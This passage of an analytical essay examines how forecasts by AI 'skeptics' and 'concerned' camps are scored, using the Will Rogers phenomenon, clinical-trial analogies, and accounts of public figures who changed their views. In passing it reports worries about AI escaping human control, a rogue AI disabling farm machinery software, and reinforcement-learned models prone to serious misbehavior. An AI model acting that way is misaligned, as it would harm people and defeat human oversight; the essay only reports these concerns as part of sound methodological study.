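But doctors in 1977 had new imaging tests, which revealed small spreading tumors that earlier doctors would have missed. Doctors now put patients with these tumors in a "bad" stage instead of a "good" one. These patients were likely to die sooner than others in the good stage but live longer than others in the bad stage, so moving them raised the survival rate in both stages without helping anyone live longer.

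Moving patients between stages can't raise survival for the whole group, so something else must explain the overall improvement. Feinstein and colleagues found that the later patients' survival was also counted from an earlier point in the disease. If doctors detect a disease sooner, patients live longer after detection even if they die on the same day they would have anyway. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which new tests could not change, survival in the two periods was similar.

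*A simple method for correcting for the Will Rogers phenomenon*, by Stander and Stander, gives an even clearer example because it uses the same patients twice. Researchers classified 3,147 people with breast cancer under two editions of a staging system. Under the newer edition, 323 people moved from stage 2 to stage 3, 20 moved from stage 3 to stage 4, and 20 moved from stage 4 to stage 3. Five-year survival rose from 82.9% to 86.1% in stage 2 and from 50.6% to 59.0% in stage 3.

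Based on the published figures, roughly 71% of the patients who moved from stage 2 to stage 3 survived, which is below the old stage 2 rate and above the old stage 3 rate. Across all 3,147 patients, survival was about 72.8% under either edition.

The same thing can happen with forecasts. Suppose three skeptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 1% and 10%, and two concerned people put it at 20% and 40%. The skeptic at 10% then starts calling themselves concerned without changing their forecast.

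| | Skeptics' forecasts | Skeptics' average | Concerned camp's forecasts | Concerned camp's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1%, 1%, 10% | 4% | 20%, 40% | 30% |
| After | 1%, 1% | 1% | 10%, 20%, 40% | 23.3% |

Both averages fall. A commentator might report that both camps had become less worried, even though all five people believe what they did before. The person who moved was more worried than the average skeptic but less worried than the average concerned person, so switching from the skeptical camp to the concerned one lowered both averages. If they later switched back, both averages would rise again.

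Stander and Stander point out that changing the definition of two groups can have the same effect as moving a member between them. If the scorer had defined "concerned" as a forecast above 15% and then lowered the threshold to 5%, the person at 10% would join the concerned camp and both averages would fall in the same way.

Medians offer only partial protection. In this example the skeptics' median stays at 1%, but the concerned camp's drops from 30% to 20%.

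The same effect appears in signed errors when everybody answers the same question, because the same outcome is subtracted from every forecast. If no catastrophe happens by the deadline, the skeptics' average error falls from +4 to +1 and the concerned camp's from +30 to about +23, so both camps look less alarmist after the move. If a catastrophe does happen, the move makes both camps look more complacent.

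A scorer can catch the mistake by checking the average of the whole group. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, an article on lung cancer surgery, explains that checking more lymph nodes can improve survival statistics within each stage without benefiting any patient, but this effect disappears when all patients are counted together. Likewise, the average of the five forecasts is 14.4% before and after the person at 10% moves. If both camps' averages fall but the overall average does not, a scorer should look for people who have changed camp.

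The two camps' averages move in the same direction only when the switcher's error lies between them. In the eight-forecaster example, S1's and S2's round-one errors of −40 were below both averages, so moving them to the concerned camp raised the skeptics' average and lowered the concerned camp's.

### Similar choices in clinical trials

Patients in clinical trials often stop their treatment or switch to another, so medical researchers have long had to decide how to count people who change groups. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) cites a review in which 98 of 100 trials reported some departure from the assigned treatment. Researchers commonly analyze such trials in three ways, each of which resembles one of the rules for camps.

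Using starting labels is equivalent to an intention-to-treat analysis. *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials* (McCoy, 2017) explains that this analysis includes every patient in the group to which the trial assigned them, whatever treatment they went on to receive. Using the label at forecast date is like an as-treated analysis, which groups patients by the treatment they actually took. The match isn't exact, because an as-treated analysis may put a patient wholly in the group for their main treatment, while the label at forecast date can divide a person's record between camps. A stayers-only score leaves out switchers, much as a per-protocol analysis leaves out patients who departed from their assigned treatment.

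None of the three corresponds to final labels. Using final labels would be like crediting a drug with everything that happened to a patient during a trial because the patient was taking it on the last day.

An intention-to-treat analysis and an estimate for people who follow their assigned treatment can differ a lot even when both are correct. Dodd and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin A in 450 Indonesian villages, in which 20% of the children assigned to receive the vitamin never got it because the distribution system didn't reach them. The intention-to-treat analysis suggested that the program cut infant deaths by about 40%. Among children who would have received the vitamin if assigned to it, the estimated reduction was more than 70%. The 40% figure is more useful for judging that distribution program, while the 70% figure is more useful for planning to add the vitamin to a common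 food, because it is closer to the effect of the vitamin itself.

Similarly, "How have the skeptics of 2022 done?" and "How good are forecasts by skeptics?" are both reasonable questions, and they can have different correct answers.

Trial researchers usually prefer to start with an intention-to-treat analysis. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, warns that leaving out people who did not follow their treatment can introduce bias, especially if their reasons differ between the groups. It also notes that many analyses described as intention-to-treat exclude some of these people. Readers should therefore check whether a scorer who claims to use starting labels has kept everyone.

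In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s, men who regularly took their placebo pills were more likely to survive five years than men who did not. This shows how different people who stick with a treatment can be from those who don't. Murray and Hernán's *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018) reports that the survival gap was 10.9 percentage points in their earlier analysis and fell to 2.5 points once they adjusted for health and other differences. The paper's main estimate is close to zero, but the uncertainty range is wide, from roughly 12 points below zero to 13 points above.

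The men who kept taking the pills differed from those who didn't in ways that affected their survival, and their persistence was a sign of those differences. People who stay in a camp may also differ from those who switch. They may follow the news less closely, hold their views more stubbornly, or have made fewer forecasts that went badly wrong.

*Assessing methods for dealing with treatment switching in randomised controlled trials* warns that excluding patients who switch treatments is particularly likely to cause bias when their chance of switching is strongly related to their underlying prognosis. The same problem arises for camps when switching is strongly related to forecasting errors, which a scorer should expect whenever people change camp because events surprised them.

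### Selection on later events

Final labels and stayers-only samples are both flawed because the scorer uses something that happened after a forecast to decide which camp it counts toward or whether it counts at all.

Epidemiologists know this problem well. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, use the example of whether winning a Nobel Prize makes scientists live longer. Suppose researchers follow scientists from the day they publish a discovery and compare those who eventually win with those who don't. Winners must survive until they receive the prize, and a scientist who dies before receiving one counts as a non-winner. The winners will therefore tend to live longer even if the prize has no effect on health.

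Scorers make a similar mistake when they use each forecaster's final label. If a failed forecast leads a skeptic to join the concerned camp, they assign that forecast to the concerned camp, even though the person was a skeptic when making it.

Yang and colleagues also consider a study that leaves out every scientist who died before 75. Later information then determines who is in the study, as it does when a scorer keeps only stayers. If the prize prolonged life, some winners would live past 75 because of it despite other health problems, so the surviving winners might be less healthy in other ways than the surviving non-winners. The comparison would then understate the benefit.

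Using later information can reverse the apparent result of a study. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes research on a type of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An analysis that used later information gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning that bad outcomes occurred at a little over half the comparison group's rate. When the researchers designed the analysis to resemble a real trial, the ratio was 1.12, which suggests no benefit and was compatible with the trial's result.

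The effect on camps is easiest to see when both start out unbiased. If 100 skeptics each forecast a different milestone at 20%, and 20 of those milestones occur, the camp's average signed error is zero. The same is true if 100 concerned people each forecast a different milestone at 60% and 60 of them occur.

Now suppose some people whose forecasts missed badly change sides. Ten skeptics whose milestones occurred, each with an error of −80, join the concerned camp. Ten concerned people whose milestones did not occur, each with an error of +60, become skeptics.

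| Rule | Skeptical camp's average error | Concerned camp's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting label | 0 | 0 |
| Label at forecast date | 0 | 0 |
| Final label | +14 | −14 |
| Stayers only | +9 | −7 |

With final labels, the skeptics appear to have expected too much progress and the concerned camp too little. Switchers take their earlier errors with them, so each camp loses some of the errors people would expect of it and gains some from the other camp. Dropping all 20 switchers removes the gained errors but does not restore the lost ones, so the averages for those who stayed are still wrong in the same directions.

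Final labels would do less damage if people switched camps for reasons unrelated to their forecasting errors, such as a new job. Those who stayed would then be a fair sample of their starting camp, apart from chance. But final labels would still mix the two camps' old forecasts, which could hide a real difference between the camps.

*Common mistakes in biostatistics* (D'Arrigo, Abd El Hafeez and colleagues, 2024) states the general principle that researchers should define groups by current exposure, not by what happens later. Starting labels and labels at forecast date both follow this principle because the scorer can fix them before the forecast's outcome is known.

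Earlier outcomes can still affect who is in a camp. In the eight-forecaster example, the skeptics' average error under the label at forecast date improves from −25 in round one to −10 in round two, even though S3 and S4, who stayed in the camp, gave exactly the same forecasts both times. S1 and S2 had learned from their mistakes and left. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning about methods that count a scientist's years before the award as years without a prize. Those methods assign the years correctly, but scientists who live long enough to win may still differ from those who don't.

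Finding this fault in an analysis doesn't prove that its conclusion is false. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, describe a study that found that Academy Award-winning actors lived almost four years longer than less successful ones. A reanalysis attributed the gap to the requirement that winners live long enough to win, and found no significant difference. Yet *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses*, which followed more than two thousand performers, again found that winners lived longer, though it does not claim that the award was the cause. Likewise, an argument that uses final labels to show that skeptics underestimated AI is weak, but the skeptics may still have underestimated it.

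### Where the comparison with trials fails

The comparison with clinical trials has an important limit, because nobody is randomly assigned to be a skeptic. Random assignment makes the groups in a large trial similar at the start, apart from chance differences, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment. An intention-to-treat analysis preserves that advantage. Grouping forecasters by their starting labels doesn't provide it, because the original skeptics and the original concerned people may already have differed in their knowledge of AI, their professions and their willingness to give extreme probabilities.

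Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they study patient records instead of running a trial. Collet, Ben and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies*, reviewed 45 studies that compared ways of handling it. They note that without random assignment, even an intention-to-treat analysis depends on researchers having measured every important factor that affects both treatment and outcome. Statistical corrections can help with recorded factors, but no such record exists for most people who argue about AI.

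We therefore can't infer from a difference between camps what would happen if somebody changed sides. In the eight-forecaster example, the starting camps' average errors differ by 25 points, but S1 and S2 raised their forecasts by 60 points when they switched.

Skepticism is also unlike a drug because it isn't clearly separate from its results. A patient's pills are separate from the patient's survival, but being skeptical about AI may partly consist of giving low probabilities, so it makes little sense to ask how much skepticism "caused" them.

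Most people who compare the camps want to know something simpler, such as whether the skeptics' forecasts were too low. That question is about what happened, so answering it doesn't require random assignment. Dodd and colleagues say that as-treated analyses of trials are never likely to be valid, because they disregard the random assignment entirely. That objection doesn't apply to scoring camps, because forecasters aren't randomly assigned to them. The label at forecast date is therefore more useful for scoring camps than an as-treated analysis is for a trial.

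Scorers could copy a practice from clinical trials, where researchers record each patient's group at the start so that nobody has to reconstruct it years later. Few people who comment on AI have left a dated statement of which camp they belonged to when they made each forecast. A scorer who sorts them by their present reputation is using final labels, perhaps without realizing it.

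## Public figures who changed their views, and verdicts on their camps

A few well-known people have publicly explained when and why they changed their minds about AI. Outside forecasting studies, their accounts are the closest thing to a dated record of who was in which camp. Some commentators treat them as evidence that one side was right all along, even though the accounts describe different kinds of change. Some people revised how fast they expect AI to improve, others revised how dangerous they think it is or what they want done about it, and one partly blamed a bad mood for the change.

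### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the techniques behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and began warning about the technology. His views on its capabilities had changed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he had once thought AI would take up to 50 years to outsmart humans, and now tentatively predicted 5 to 20. He had also considered artificial neural networks inferior to the brain, until the progress of the previous five years made him doubt it.

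It is harder to tell whether Hinton changed his mind about the danger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that he put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but gives no earlier figure. Hinton may have always believed that machines smarter than people would be dangerous, and become alarmed only because he now expected them sooner.

The date of Hinton's change is also uncertain. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying he could not talk freely about AI safety while Google was paying him. So his resignation shows only that he had changed his mind by May 2023, and he may have done so well before. Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, adds that Hinton left partly because of his age.

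Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, changed his mind over several months. Time reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI could surpass humans. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, he wrote that he had ignored the harmful uses of AI research because its results seemed so far from human abilities, and that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. The change in his view of AI's capabilities seems to have caused much of the change in his view of its danger.

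In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio mentions his earlier warnings about discrimination and about the concentration of AI expertise and power in a few hands. So calling the Bengio of 2020 a skeptic can be accurate only if it refers to loss of control, not to AI's harms in general.

Press coverage can mislead scorers. In May 2023 a BBC headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says in his essay that he never told the BBC or any other outlet that.

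### Smith, Borretti and Patel in 2026

In early 2023 the economics blogger Noah Smith argued that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would not destroy humanity. Three years later he published a gloomy post about AI disempowering humanity, and readers asked what had changed his mind. He answered in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that the simple explanation was that his rabbit was sick and he was in a bad mood. He had always expected something posthuman to replace humanity eventually, and a couple of months earlier he had argued that superintelligent AI would probably coexist peacefully with people. To that extent, the gloomy post reflected a change of tone.

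But Smith also says he has become much more worried about a catastrophe that kills people. In 2023 he thought an LLM could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it or by teaching them how. He had not foreseen that LLMs would soon write and run software with little supervision. His greatest fear now is that a terrorist will use such a system to design deadly viruses and hack into automated laboratories that can make them. He also worries that a rogue AI could disable the software in farm machinery and cause mass starvation, though he ranks this lower because people could probably get another company's AI to fix it. He still thinks robots are highly unlikely to exterminate humanity in the near future.

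Smith's case would be hard to score. He gave no probability of catastrophe in either post, and he thinks his 2023 argument was probably right about the LLMs that existed then. He says it would still be right today if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". He has moved toward the concerned camp, but it isn't clear that any of his forecasts has failed.

The programmer Fernando Borretti changed his mind mostly about how dangerous AI is. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) describes his move from general optimism to extreme concern. He had hoped getting AI systems to behave as intended would be a normal engineering problem. He now thinks reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, has made the systems harder to understand and more prone to serious misbehavior. He had also assumed people would want to stay in control of AI, but he now expects them to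 give up control, either because their competitors do or because they come to trust AI's judgment more than their own.

Borretti also changed his mind about politics. He used to think that if AI took everyone's jobs, he could live happily on a government income, reading books and throwing parties. Then he began to ask why a state would keep paying people who had no economic or political power.

Borretti described both his old and new views in a September 2026 essay, so his account of the old ones comes from memory. His earlier posts might confirm them but might not show when they changed. He says his view of control changed gradually, through many small observations, such as people treating ChatGPT as an oracle.

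The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel left a much better record. In June 2025, Patel (2025) gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a human does. That December, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he pointed out that AI companies were laboriously training models in particular skills, such as using Excel. He argued that either models would soon learn on the job, making this training pointless, or AGI was not imminent.

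On November 13, 2026, Patel (2026) announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Earlier that year, he wrote, he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. His recollection fits what he published in 2025, when he gave 2032 as his date for AI that could learn on the job and said such an AI might quickly become superintelligent.

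AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his view. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the subject. Patel thinks AI will make similar progress in AI research because that field, like mathematics, offers many results that a computer can check.

Patel changed his mind about the pace of progress. He had already taken the danger seriously in June 2025, when he called a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "totally plausible" and said that preparing for it made sense. He also kept his complaint that AI learns poorly. Eleven days after announcing his new view, Patel (2026) still said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI was worse than humans at almost everything and could not be his video editor. He switched camps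 if forecasters are sorted by their expected dates, but perhaps not if they are sorted by their view of the danger.

### Moves toward less urgency

Patel had moved the other way a year earlier. In a June 2025 essay, he wrote that trying to use LLMs in his own work had led him to expect powerful AI later than before. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building tools for tasks like tidying transcripts and picking clips, and he rated the models' work five out of ten. Unlike his human editors, the models didn't improve with feedback. He thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He had firsthand evidence for his change of view, but he didn't give his earlier dates, so the size of the change is unknown.

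In a comment on Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put his median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, at 2028, a year later than his median when he was writing the scenario. But Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that by November 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* that Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, concluded in early 2026 that AI development was in a slump, then reversed that judgment about two months later. This case is weaker than the other two because Twyman is summarizing a podcast episode and his chronology is imprecise.

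All three men came to expect slower progress, but none of these accounts includes a lower estimate of the danger. Slower progress doesn't necessarily make AI safer, though it might by giving people longer to prepare.

The 2023 study of 22 forecasters provides better evidence of reduced worry, since six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. The published results use aliases, so these people won't be counted among the public figures who changed their views.

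### Signatures and policy demands

Signing a statement can make someone appear to change camps. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. Pinker is known for dismissing fears of an AI takeover, so someone sorting people by their public actions might conclude that he has joined the concerned camp.

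The petition's wording doesn't require signers to forecast a catastrophe. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the main charge, that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signers also accuse the company of undercutting its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. Somebody could sign because they believe Anthropic's warnings and think the company is adding to the danger, or because they don't believe the warnings and think the company is using them to gain power.

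The signers come from both camps. They include Guillaume Verdon, a prominent accelerationist, and Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* notes that the campaign drew support both from people who want AI progress to slow down and from people who want it to speed up. Pinker may have revised his forecast, but his signature is very weak evidence that he did.

Someone can also change their policy view and say outright that their forecast is the same. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport advocates intervention against the leading AI companies. He was finally persuaded when he saw Anthropic employees who seemed willing to risk a disaster for a vision he considers absurd. He wants to change how this small group of companies pursues AI research, not to stop the research. If the camps are sorted by policy, Newport has moved toward the concerned camp,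 but he is still a skeptic about superintelligence, as his title makes plain.

### Three verdicts

Three writers have judged the record of a camp or one of its representatives. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, credits the people who were already worried about AI in 2015, when he was a journalist and thought they were wasting their time. Marcus faults much the same camp for claiming that AGI was near. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, grades Zitron, who has argued for years that AI is a failing business with little room to improve.

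| | Matthews | Marcus | Luu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | People he met at a 2015 conference, plus later forecasters from the same circles | "Doomers", especially those who said AGI was near | Ed Zitron |
| When membership was fixed | Partly in 2015, partly in hindsight | No date given | Zitron was a skeptic throughout |
| Which predictions | AI's importance, progress in 2025, company revenue, investment | The date of AGI, political behavior | Company revenue, user numbers, model progress |
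| Do they concern catastrophe? | Hardly | Hardly | No |

Matthews attended the 2015 conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and was dismayed that AI dominated the discussion. Eleven years later, he thinks he was obviously wrong. He remembers meeting, among others, Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who is responsible for the personality of Anthropic's AI model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI safety group Redwood Research.

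Matthews admits that Askell and Shlegeris didn't start working full-time on AI safety until a little after 2015. He is therefore crediting the 2015 camp partly with people who committed to it later, much like a scorer who uses final labels. He may also have forgotten more of the people who didn't succeed, since he says he doesn't recall everyone he spoke to, and a stranger who went on to run part of Anthropic is easier to remember than one who bet on AI and didn't succeed.

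These three people made career choices rather than dated forecasts, so Matthews turns to others for numbers. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, and Matthews says the real figure was on course for $650–700 billion. He calls Ajeya Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's forecasts for 2025 very accurate, except that they expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. So the errors he mentions are mostly underestimates, even though he chose these forecasters as examples of people who took AI seriously.

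None of these numbers measures danger, and Matthews doesn't claim they do. He says his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously, not to reject a particular estimate of its risks. His evidence supports that modest claim well, but not the claim that the people he met were right about catastrophe. He also discloses that he now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research.

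Marcus criticizes a narrower group, those who have "screamed that AGI is nigh", but he doesn't say who belongs to it or list their forecasts. His only example is a tweet by Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which he concedes may not represent all doomers. In an essay drafted in summer 2025, he called timelines of two to three years laughable, but those timelines run until at least mid-2027, so they had not yet failed when he published his verdict. He rejected them partly because he saw no evidence that LLMs could outcompete human scientists at anything except menial work, but that reason weakened about a year later, when an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

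Much of Marcus's criticism is about the effects of the warnings. He argues that doomers gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that LLMs were critical to the nation's survival. He may be right, but these effects have no bearing on whether the warnings were accurate, since even a correct warning that a bank is about to fail can start the run that brings it down.

Marcus's own camp is also debatable. He says he isn't a doomer, but he wants society to work much harder on AI safety and thinks even 10 to 20 years would not be long to prepare. If membership depended on policy views, he could be in the camp he is criticizing.

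Luu's verdict is the most careful of the three and also the narrowest. He chose Zitron as the most widely cited AI skeptic he had come across. To avoid picking only the worst mistakes, he asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions, right or wrong, and checked the list against the original posts. He then removed predictions that could never be proved false or were almost certain to come true.

One of the predictions he left out was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A critic on Reddit had counted it as wrong because OpenAI didn't collapse. Luu points out that OpenAI did raise the money, so the prediction was correct but nearly worthless, because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options.

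Keeping predictions of near-certain events can greatly improve a forecaster's score. Suppose someone makes ten bold predictions with 99% confidence and all ten fail. Their Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible. If they add 90 predictions of near-certain events, also at 99%, and all of them come true, their score improves to about 0.10, which looks excellent.

Most of the predictions Luu kept were wrong, and they were often too low. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% the next year. He also said Google's chief executive should lose his job for forecasting 500 million users of its Gemini AI, which reached 750 million. Luu has been just as critical of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, an optimist. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the same predictions and got 7%.

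Zitron's record is poor, but we can't infer much from it about other skeptics, because Luu chose him for his fame. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that positions with no room for doubt attract the biggest audiences, and that the attention then hardens an opinion into a personal brand. If so, the most cited skeptics will tend to be more extreme than average. Zitron's predictions are also about the AI business rather than catastrophe, and someone who shares none of his doubts could still think extinction is very unlikely.

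### Do conversions show which side was right?

Hinton, Bengio, Smith, Borretti and Matthews all moved toward the concerned camp, and it is tempting to treat this as a verdict in itself. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. More people have moved from skepticism to concern than the other way.
2. They moved because of evidence about AI.
3. They judged that evidence independently, so many conversions count for much more than one.
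4. The evidence was about how dangerous AI is, which is what the camps disagree about.
5. So the concerned camp was probably right about the danger.

The first premise may be true, but a list of famous converts can't establish it, because converts get more attention than people who keep their views. In July 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced at a press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that he said he was using the publicity to steer people into AI safety. Its reporter also talked to more than 20 mathematicians at the congress where the medal was awarded and was surprised to find many of them optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, but none of them made headlines for that view.

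Converts and critics with similar messages can get very different amounts of attention. Lichtenberg compares two researchers who warned about AI when they resigned from Anthropic in 2026. Mrinank Sharma's post in February got about a million views, and Jacob Coxon's in September got more than 100 million.

The relative size of the camps also affects how many conversions readers hear about. If there are 900 skeptics and 100 concerned people, and 5% of each camp switches sides, 45 people will convert to concern and five to skepticism. If the press covers 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, readers will hear of 18 conversions to concern and one to skepticism, even though members of both camps were equally likely to switch.

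Smith's rabbit is a small exception to the second premise, and incentives are a bigger one. AI executives have often warned about existential risk, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that critics have sometimes dismissed these warnings as marketing. Zalewski suggests that writers may gain readers by taking a stronger position. But a conversion can be more credible when it goes against the person's incentives. Hinton gave up a senior job to speak freely, and Bengio wrote that he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry.

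Some people who appear to switch camps may not have changed their beliefs. Zvi, in *AI #189*, calls the wave of resignations and public warnings in autumn 2026 a "preference cascade". In a preference cascade, people voice opinions they had kept to themselves once enough others have spoken first.

The third premise fails more clearly, because many people were reacting to the same few events. ChatGPT startled Bengio, and the arrival of AI coding agents changed Smith's view of the danger. Twyman reports that one model, Claude Opus 4.5, changed the outlook of Wiblin, the programmer Andrej Karpathy, and tens of thousands of other programmers.

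Converts to a camp are much weaker evidence that it is right when they are all reacting to the same news. If each convert is right 60% of the time and the two camps start out equally likely to be right, ten people who independently convert to one camp raise the odds that it is right to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. If all ten are reacting to one event and would all be right or wrong together, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

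Converts also influence each other. In an information cascade, people who see enough others take a position copy them instead of relying on their own judgment. If the first two of the ten converts think for themselves and the other eight copy them, the odds are 2.25 to 1. Even careful forecasters may do some copying, since those in the 2023 study treated their trusted peers' changes of mind as important evidence.

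A belief that people copy from each other can still be true. Lichtenberg makes this point about the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the number of people who repeat a warning isn't a good measure of its truth.

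The fourth premise holds for some converts and not for others. Smith, Borretti and Bengio gave reasons for thinking AI more dangerous. But the only figures Hinton gave for both before and after he changed his view were dates, and Patel's 2026 essay was also about dates. Pinker and Newport don't belong on the list, since neither is known to have raised any forecast.

Counting conversions also gives different answers depending on when it is done. In June 2025 Patel and Kokotajlo had both recently pushed back their predicted dates, and by Twyman's account commentators were still turning bearish in early 2026. Anyone counting then could have concluded that the skeptics were winning. Within a year, Patel, Kokotajlo and Wiblin had all reversed themselves.

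The best reply is to look at the converts' reasons rather than their number. Matthews explains that in 2015 he took the lack of preparation for AI by mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers as a reason to doubt that it would be so important. AI then advanced far beyond what most of those institutions had anticipated, so this rule of thumb, which many skeptics relied on, had failed. Patel likewise points to specific results in mathematics that he had not expected so soon. Readers can check these reasons regardless of whether the converts influenced each other or how many other people changed their minds.

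This reply works well for capabilities. It shows that some intelligent skeptics expected too little of AI, and why, but it can't show how wrong the average skeptic was, because people who weren't surprised have no reason to write about changing their minds.

Evidence that AI is improving quickly doesn't settle how dangerous it will be, because people can accept that evidence and still disagree about what AI will do. In the November 2026 debate that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. They agreed that even Erdil's figure was high enough for society to need a serious plan. But they disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

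## How revisions after new AI models affect the scores

People who never change camp still revise their forecasts, often soon after a major AI model comes out. A scorer then has several answers from one person to the same question and must decide which to count. The choice matters more for people who switch camps, because their old and new forecasts may belong to different camps.

### Forecasts made on different dates

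Later forecasts are easier to get right because the forecaster has seen more evidence and there is less time left for surprises. Suppose someone forecasts whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. Before the first toss, the correct forecast is 25%, which gives an expected Brier score (the squared error, so lower is better) of about 0.19. After the first toss, the correct forecast is either 50% or 0%, and the expected score falls to about 0.13, even though the forecaster is no more skillful than before.

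Comparing forecasts made at different times can hide a difference in skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. For events due at the end of December, a superforecaster's forecasts from March would look no better on that measure than a regular forecaster's from November.

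Published comparisons sometimes mix dates in this way. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) warns that the forecasts it compares come from different days. The AI company Mantic generated its forecasts on June 16, while those from the forecasting site Metaculus date from August 11, eight weeks later.

A difference of even a few days in when people make their forecasts can matter. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview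 of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone who answered after that could have known that AI had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

Matching forecasts by date solves this, but the scorer has to choose how wide a window to use. A narrow window means the forecasters had nearly the same information, but it may contain few forecasts. A window of several months contains more, but a major model may come out during it.

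### Last forecasts and time averages

When forecasters can revise their answers, a scorer can either count only the last forecast before the question resolves or average the scores over the whole time the question was open. The two methods can rank the same forecasters differently.

Suppose two people forecast an event that does happen. Forecaster A says 10% for the first half of the period, then sees a new AI model and says 90% for the second half. Forecaster B says 50% throughout.

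| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in first half | 10% | 50% |
| Forecast in second half | 90% | 50% |
| Brier score of last forecast | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Time-averaged Brier score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Signed error of last forecast | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Time-averaged signed error | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A wins easily on the last forecast, but B wins on the time average because A's early score of 0.81 was so bad. A and B have the same average signed error over the whole period, both too low, but A looks almost unbiased if only the last forecasts are counted.

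The time average also depends on when the model comes out. If A had switched to 90% before 30% of the period had passed, A would have won on both measures. If the event had not happened, A's last forecast would have scored 0.81 and B's 0.25, so last-forecast scoring rewards a revision only when it moves toward the actual outcome.

Scoring only the last forecasts helps a reader decide whom to consult just before a deadline. Averaging scores over time better shows how well someone would have done by relying on a forecaster throughout. For decisions that take years to carry out, such as building defenses against AI-assisted cyberattacks, the early forecasts may be the only useful ones.

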